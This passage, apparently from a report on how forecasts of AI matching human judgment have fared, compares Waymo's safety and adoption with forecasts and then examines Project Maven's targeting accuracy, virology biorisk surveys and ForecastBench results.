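Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be usefully compared with those of human drivers sooner. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The table also includes the independent IIHS study, which used different years and a different measure. The table's intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they account for random variation in the number of crashes but not for errors in the comparison.

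| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, 271.3 million miles | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, 271.3 million miles | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury, 271.3 million miles | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash a person would report to police, about 50 million miles (IIHS) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |

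Luck can't explain gaps of this size, but a bias in the comparison could. The simplest bias is in reporting. Waymo must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, about every crash that causes an injury. Human drivers often don't report theirs. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upward to include them. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

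*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS figures, accounted for differences in reporting by keeping only the driverless crashes that the researchers judged, from written descriptions, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The method depends on the researchers' judgment of each description, and they say it can't keep up as fleets grow. It also relies on mileage data from Waymo, which other companies don't publish for their own cars.

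Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the units differ. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed cars, so the fair human figure is crashed vehicles per mile, which was 3.3 per million miles in the United States in 2022. Using the more familiar figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles would make the same driverless car look much worse.

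The location of the driving matters most of all, as the figures for Waymo's five longest-running areas show.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
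| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate is similar everywhere, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The claim that the cars are "ten times safer" in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on the estimated rate for human drivers there. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. But it has no mileage data by time of day, so it can't adjust for human drivers' higher crash rate late at night.

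IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. In Austin its rate was 4% higher, based on few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency in which crashes police record. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes, the human rate would look too low, making Waymo look worse than it is. Across all four cities, IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

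Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right group for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent. A forecast that AI will match a careful driver sets a higher bar, and nobody has good enough data to test it, because no one records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out motorways too, and its five areas get little snow.

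Within those limits, Waymo's cars have gone well past field parity for injuries. This evidence is stronger than any so far for AI diagnosis because it comes from ordinary use over a long period, but it covers one company's system in a few American cities. Whether it settles a forecast that "self-driving cars" would be safer than people depends on whether the forecaster meant some cars in some places or cars in general.

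### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo served five American metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that its service covered 14 cities by September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. That is more than the ten Brooks thought it had a good chance of reaching in 2026. To disprove his forecast about 50 large cities, Waymo would still have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027.

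Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, over 300 in Austin and over 200 each in Atlanta and Miami. Nashville and Dallas have about 100 each, and the newer cities have fewer. The total is at least 3,600, roughly double the 1,836 that Brooks cites for August 2025. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the cars had passed 300 million miles by late October. Waymo also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

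Zoox is a distant second in the United States. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles without a steering wheel. Cruise, a General Motors company, once led the field. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended its permits, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024. The Chinese company Baidu reported over 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

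Tesla's service was much smaller than Elon Musk had promised. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double its fleet there, which meant about 60 cars. Brooks found that at the end of 2025 the cars in the paid service still had a Tesla employee in the front seat, and that Tesla was not operating in any of the six other cities it had named. In January 2026 Tesla said it had begun giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

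Regulators have also looked into behaviour that crash rates barely capture. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled the software in over 3,000 cars. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry into similar cases in Austin. That month a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into that crash too. Since October 2025 it has also been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software in about 2.9 million cars, after reports of cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes.

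If a self-driving car passes a school bus in a way a competent person would not but hits no one, the injury count stays the same. Parents and regulators may still stop trusting the cars long before the statistics change. Cruise, for example, lost its permits after one crash.

### How large a share of rides by 2030?

The median expert in LEAP expects autonomous vehicles of Level 4 or above to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. This is one of the easier AI forecasts to check, because it specifies a quantity, a country, a year and a minimum level of automation. The forecast is about adoption, which depends on permits, funding and manufacturing as well as safety.

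One of the panel's superforecasters has published his reasoning. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, interviewed Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP. Mayland began with the wording and considered whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before 2030. He then checked the institute's starting figure, which was that driverless cars provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. That figure covered only Waymo, and he noted that other companies might be less open about their numbers. Next he compared the spread of earlier technologies, which tend to grow slowly, then quickly, then level off, and judged that driverless taxis were near the start of the fast part. Growth had been roughly doubling each year, so he kept it doubling:

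0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

He then imagined that his forecast had turned out to be wrong and asked why. It might have been too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned its existing cars into robotaxis all at once, or too high if a bad accident led to a backlash. One year without growth would cut his 2030 figure in half, to 8.6%.

Mayland's forecast of 17.3% for 2030 is close to the experts' 20%, but the experts expected faster growth through 2027. The median expert gave 7.3% for 2027, over three times Mayland's figure. Reaching that from 0.27% would require tripling every year until 2027, after which growth of about 40% a year would be enough to reach 20% in 2030. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the difficulty of expanding city by city.

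The current share can only be estimated. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024. If that was 0.27% of the market, Americans were taking about 720 million ride-hailing trips a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in its five main areas. At about eight miles per ride, the 2025 average including empty trips, that is about 6.3 million rides, or 0.9% of the market if its size has not changed. Mayland's path gives 0.8% for that quarter, and the experts' path gives 1.4%. Including Waymo's newer cities and its competitors would raise the estimate a little, while accounting for market growth would lower it.

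Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo now gives four million rides a month. That would be about 1.7% of the market and would put the experts ahead. But Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has 3,600 cars, so each would have to give about 37 rides a day, or one every 39 minutes around the clock. The figure is probably too high unless the fleet is much larger than that.

An earlier extrapolation shows how much these calculations depend on the period chosen. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million a week by early 2026. The mileage for spring 2026 implies about half that. Rides could grow 25-fold in two years from a tiny base, but that rate could not last once each further increase required thousands of cars.

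A 20% share in a market of the same size would be about 11 million rides a week, over twenty times the pace of spring 2026. That would take more than 70,000 cars if each stays as busy as it is now. It would also take a lot of money. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was only 8% higher than a year earlier, although the division includes other businesses. *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, which together equal about two and a half years of the division's losses at the current rate.

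Mayland's path has fitted the first year and a half better than the experts' path. The 2027 figure will be a much sharper test of both than the 2030 figure. If the share is near 2% in 2027, it could still reach the experts' 20% by 2030, but only if growth sped up to more than doubling every year, whereas they expected it to slow down.

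## Forecasts about identifying military targets

Since at least the 1980s, defence planners have expected machines to be able to identify targets, but there is much less evidence for checking their forecasts than for checking those about diagnosis or driving. Forecasters also tend to treat "identifying targets" as one skill, although it involves three different judgments.

### Detection, distinction and proportionality

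Detection means noticing an object in an image and naming its type, such as a tank or a lorry. The other two judgments come from international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, which means telling them apart from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

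| Judgment | Typical question | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is that a tank? | Measurable, since people and software can examine the same images |
| Distinction | Is the man beside it a fighter? | Measurable only if someone later establishes who he was |
| Proportionality | Is destroying it worth the likely civilian deaths? | No agreed right answer to measure against |

Proportionality is the hardest of the three to test. In an experiment published in 2020, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military and academic experts about hypothetical strikes, and the experts differed widely over how many civilian deaths were acceptable. An AI could therefore match one commander's judgment but not another's.

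Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, separates the "easy" proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that harm the fewest civilians from the "hard" one of deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem. In Sharkey's hypothetical strike near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the deaths to 50, but it can't determine whether an attack that kills 50 children is acceptable.

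### Plans and roadmaps with dates

In 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Its planners set target years for each step, and one intended product was an army vehicle that could drive itself across country. By the late 1980s the test vehicle could follow a road, and DARPA was winding the project down. The agency had set the target years as goals while seeking money from Congress, so they were not median forecasts, but anyone who had planned an army around them would have been decades too early.

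Later roadmaps were more cautious about lethal decisions. In its plan for unmanned aircraft from 2009 to 2047, the US Air Force expected AI eventually to make combat decisions within legal limits, but it left permission for lethal decisions to political and military leaders. In its roadmap for 2011 to 2036, the Pentagon promised "unprecedented levels of autonomy" but also said that people would decide on the use of force "for the foreseeable future". In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argue that the research under way contradicted this assurance. The years 2036 and 2047 are the ends of the planning periods, not forecasts of when machines will match soldiers.

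The ESPAI survey has no question about identifying military targets. The forecasts that analysts can check come from individual writers and defence planners, who seldom stated probabilities.

### Forecasts from the 1990s for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Several forecasts concerned automatic target recognition, the military's term for software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data. One said that an unmanned sensor would recognise targets by itself, and another, from the novel, that a gun would find a target and fire automatically.

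Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army rated the forecasts in the fields they knew. A forecast scored 1 if entirely true, 0 if not true at all, and something in between if partly true. It counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a prototype of the technology that had passed its tests, a company offering the technology for sale, or a military using it, even experimentally. Where the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to the best-informed raters.

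The result depends on what counts as a success.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rating | 76% |
| Forecasts rated at least half true | 81% |
| Forecasts rated more than half true | 73% |
| Forecasts that named a promising line of research | 89% |

The last measure is the most lenient. It would also have counted Schwartz's failed 1970 forecast about computers in medicine as a success, because diagnosis by computer was still an active research field in 2000. Another study, which counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the forecast year, found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded.

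Even the strictest row in the table is a weak test of forecasts about human-level judgment. "A system will use automated target recognition" comes true once one such system exists, even if it can't match a soldier, work in snow or recognize camouflaged targets. Kott and Perconti chose this test to score the technology separately from politics, since militaries may not use a new technology until they need it in a war. The test is a sensible way to judge a research budget, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about when AI will match people at identifying targets.

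Other choices also affected the score. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became an unconditional prediction. They left out technologies too secret to assess from published sources, and they did not count important technologies the forecasters had not mentioned. They also did not compare the score with that of an uninformed forecaster. Nearly all the statements were predictions that something would exist, so a person who answered "yes" to every one would have scored about as well.

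The results differed widely by subject. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 87%, against 65% for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Some forecasts about target recognition were classed under sensing and others under weapons, so the 87% average can't be read as the record for target recognition.

### Arkin and Sharkey on the laws of war

The best-known argument about whether machines could follow the laws of war began with a forecast that had no date. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, and it feels no anger or fear. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people sometimes do. That human failing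 may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin's human baseline was a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. These figures measure misconduct, not how often well-meaning soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. A robot could mistreat far fewer civilians than soldiers do and still mistake far more of them for fighters. Arkin listed telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining" and said it was too early to know whether the effort would succeed.

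Sharkey, then a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in 2012 that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. But he suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense and an understanding of the battlefield, might be impossible to compute. In a footnote, he said he could not rule out a surprise.

In autumn 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and five years later the US military was using similar software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. If that counts as limited discrimination, it arrived in about five years rather than the fifty Sharkey forecast. He could fairly reply that he meant telling civilians from combatants, and that he had already granted that sensors could detect people. Like the dispute over speech transcription in the 2016 ESPAI,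 this one depends on what a judge counts as part of the task.

Sharkey was doubtful mainly because the law doesn't define a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code. The Geneva Conventions rely on common sense, and a later protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Machine learning weakens this objection, because a network learns from labelled examples without a written definition. But someone still has to label the examples, and an analyst looking at drone video often doesn't know who the people in it were. A network trained on those labels would also learn the analysts' mistakes.

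Human Rights Watch went further than Sharkey in *Losing Humanity* (2012), saying that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the standards of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. Wood (2025) defends modern autonomous weapons against such critics and sees them as a step towards less brutal wars, despite their limitations. Some of this disagreement is about where the weapons would operate. A weapon that can't tell fighters from civilians might be unlawful in a city but still lawful in a stretch of open sea that civilian ships have left.

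Neither side's forecast is easy to test. Arkin wrote in a later article that robots can "ultimately" outperform soldiers, a claim with no deadline, and nobody can prove that a machine will never manage a task. Arkin did say he would not oppose a ban if the weapons could not reduce civilian deaths. Sharkey also objects that machines cannot be held responsible, and that objection would stand even if they became more accurate than people.

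### Project Maven's accuracy

Most of the published figures come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI. The software company Palantir built most of the project's main product, Maven Smart System, which now combines many kinds of data on one digital map.

In the first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days. UAS Vision reports that accuracy rose to about 80% after just over a week and several software updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the same 80% figure, citing the news site Defense One.

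In her 2026 history of the project, the journalist Katrina Manson describes a less successful start in Somalia that same winter. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book, special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later began using it again, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, but its detections were still wrong more than half the time.

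Both accounts may be right, because "80% accurate" and "wrong more than half the time" can describe the same system. Suppose a video shows 100 real objects, and the software correctly marks 80 of them but also marks 100 things that aren't there. It has found 80% of the objects, but 56% of its 180 marks are false. A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless its publisher states whether it measures the share of real objects found or the share of marks that are correct.

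The only direct comparison with people comes from reporting by Bloomberg, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, a rate that fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training data came mostly from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that she found a similar drop in models whose success rate was 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against yellow ground.

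| Setting | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of trial (2017) | About 60% | Not given |
| Middle East, just over a week later | About 80% | Not given |
| Identifying a tank (reported in 2024) | About 60% | 84% |
| Identifying a tank in snow | 30% | Not given |
| Afghanistan | 70% | Not given |
| Philippines | 30% | Not given |

On these figures, Maven had not reached test parity even for detection. The figures are weak evidence, though, because the reports don't give the number of images, the rate of false alarms or the time each side had, and soldiers may also do worse in snow. The comparison is nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved since, so it probably understates what the software can do now.

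The drop in performance in unfamiliar terrain is more informative than any single score. In early 2022 the algorithms did badly with Ukraine's snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson describes engineers gathering new satellite images and retraining the models overnight. Kraus reports that by May a US Army unit was regularly sending the Ukrainians possible targets found with Maven's help, with a record of 267 in one day. A forecaster who knew only the Afghan score in 2021 would have been too optimistic about the first weeks in Ukraine. Judging from those weeks alone would then have led to a forecast that was too pessimistic about the summer.

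Putting the software on weapons has gone less well. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she studied, although some algorithms could at times recognise a Chinese destroyer. The reasons she gives include late deliveries and bureaucratic infighting as well as the technology.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Official statements from the past two years describe Maven's speed and reach but seldom its accuracy. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) attributes the figure in the title to a Pentagon official. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. NATO bought its own version in 2025. Wide use is weak evidence of accuracy, as it was with the early mammogram software.

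The largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says the command has confirmed using AI tools, and that her own reporting identifies Maven as one of them. The command says AI has cut some steps from days or hours to seconds.

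People still approve the strikes, but they have less time to think about each one. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Checking 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or an eight-hour shift for more than 100 people. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm.

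Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't require a person to approve every target. Some weapons have operated independently for years in narrow roles. In 2012, Sharkey gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar signals that aren't in its database of friendly ones, and pointed out that it can't tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft post or the roof of a school. Militaries accepted this weapon long before any machine could distinguish military from civilian targets as the law requires, so a forecast of when militaries will use autonomous weapons is a poor guide to when machines will be able to make that distinction.

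On the first day of the war in Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 120 children. Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The site had once been a military facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a system not linked to the main military database.

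Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. Headlines such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) present AI as the main cause, though the article lists it as one of several.

Better detection would not have saved the school, because the building was where the database placed it. The failure was in telling a civilian site from a military one, and it came from an old record and from staff who thought a machine had checked it. Arkin had hoped that robots would avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that doesn't fit expectations. At Minab, people using an AI system made that mistake, and the system perhaps made it easier. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of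 AI to check intelligence.

### Why this record is weaker than those for medicine and driving

Outsiders can't see the military's tests. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. By contrast, Waymo has to report its injury crashes to a regulator, and the researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial published their results whichever way they turned out. A military can also choose to release only its best figures, so the few that become public may not be typical.

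Opponents also adapt to avoid being identified. Soldiers camouflage vehicles, build decoys and wear civilian clothes, and Sharkey observed that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Software may score well only until the enemy learns which features it relies on. This makes trend extrapolation riskier here than for reading mammograms, since tumours don't change their appearance in response to the software.

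Often nobody establishes whether a military target was identified correctly. After an air strike, the attacker may have no access to the site, and the two sides may disagree about who was killed. Errors are easier to confirm in medicine and driving, where a biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer and a crash leaves a damaged car.

A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how long the facts can take to emerge. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm, but a scorer who counted detections would record the case as a success. The military rejected the survivor's claim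 and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from Manson's book.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm rose in Somalia after Maven was introduced there. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise because, as he notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, and the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

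Official inquiries have also been slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's reporting that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the Minab attack. As of September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

Records of human targeting errors are also incomplete. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake only after journalists had investigated. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Both claims could be true, but testing them would require counting how often soldiers and software each mistake civilians for targets under similar conditions, and strikes that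 nobody investigates would be missing from both counts.

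## Forecasts about virology problem-solving and about forecasting itself

Outsiders can check few forecasts about military targeting because armies rarely release results. Forecasts about two other kinds of judgment are easier to check. Survey teams asked experts when AI would match leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and when it would match the best human forecasters. Both questions defined the human level by a score. AI reached the virologists' level within months of the survey and probably reached the forecasters' level in 2026.

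### When AI would match a team of virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute published the virology forecasts in July 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (an LLM is a large language model). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

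The survey was mainly about risk. Respondents gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then answered again for 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and estimated when AI would reach such levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot experiments.

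The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most experts expected AI to reach the levels in the survey between 2030 and 2040. For the virology test, the median respondent said after 2030. Superforecasters did not do much better than experts, since the institute reports that both groups expected the capabilities that raise the risk to take until 2030.

After collecting the forecasts, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the human teams and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. Jasper Götting and colleagues, who built the test, reported that month that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists working alone averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. Although the best team was harder to match than a typical specialist, the median forecast was still more than five years too late.

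Respondents had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well the best team would do, because the researchers measured the teams only afterwards. If they overrated the team, their dates would have been too late even if they judged the AI correctly. This is also only one miss, but the institute thinks AI had probably reached a second level too, on long written questions about biological risk. If so, the forecast for that level was also too late.

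### How the late date affected the risk estimates

The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The 0.3% already contains a view about timing. Let p be an expert's probability that AI would match the team by early 2026, and r her estimate of the risk if it didn't. To be consistent, her overall estimate has to satisfy

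0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. If r is 0.25%, p is 4%. This calculation is rough because it combines two medians, but it shows how a late forecast date keeps an overall risk estimate low. Once o3 had matched the team, the experts' answers implied a risk of 1.5%. An official who had read only the 0.3% estimate would have been planning for a fifth of that risk.

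An expert might raise her estimate because an early pass would show that AI was improving faster than she had thought, so the higher figure doesn't mean that passing a test causes epidemics. The experts believed that governments and companies could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts do demanding laboratory work, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies added protections against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

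### A laboratory trial that went the other way

In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to study whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, which a test of written answers can't show. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the result. According to its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected about 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, but about 5% did. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

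Forecasters therefore underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory. The laboratory trial doesn't test field parity, because it measured what novices could do with AI, not how AI's judgment compares with a virologist's. But the trial was closer to ordinary practice than the test was, and a high test score turned out to be a poor guide to the trial's results.

### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

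The institute also runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems forecast real events. Each round has 500 questions. The organisers generate half automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before the deadline.

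The human side consists of 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems answer later questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the contest's data, gives the superforecasters' figures for the 57 market questions whose outcomes are known:

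0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative result means that the superforecasters, as a group, did better than the market. The institute compares each AI system with the superforecasters' median forecast. A commenter on one of the institute's posts objected that this is unfair to the AI, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection applies less to the leading AI systems, many of which also combine several models' forecasts.

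### Dates for AI matching the best forecasters

In 2025 the election analyst Nate Silver said on a podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two years. The Forecasting Research Institute quoted both that October when it published its own trend line. The superforecasters' score was then 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101 (lower is better), and AI was improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 15 months. The institute itself projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

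Metaculus made a similar projection from its own data, expecting simple bots, which run one prompt through a standard model, to beat its professional forecasters around June 2027. Elsewhere it estimated that the extra software in the best bots, which searches for news and combines several forecasts, was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Subtracting those nine months suggests that the best bots would beat the professionals around September 2026.

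LEAP asked its panel the same kind of question in its fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. All three dates were later than the one projected by the institute's trend line, which had been public for four months. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, explained that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI".

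The panel's members were also more sceptical than their dates suggest. Many who gave an early date argued that beating the baseline wouldn't mean much, because the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024 and many questions reward access to data. One member pointed out that if the institute tests enough systems, one will eventually pass by chance.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). They gave no date. They think people are already close to the limit of accuracy because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Their prediction allows for AI matching trained people, so only a clear AI lead would count against it.

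### The ForecastBench result of July 2026

AI systems matched superforecasters on the automatically generated questions in May 2026. On market questions, superforecasters still led the best AI system in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the contest's 100-point index, but a system from the company Cassi AI passed them on 29 June. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall.

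The p-value for Cassi was 0.41. If its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data can't distinguish these systems from the superforecasters, but that doesn't show they are equally accurate. The institute wrote "likely" and warned that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

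### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus compares bots with a live human team. For its spring 2026 contest, ten professionals with strong records on the site forecast 99 questions that bots also answered. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

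Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team and compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

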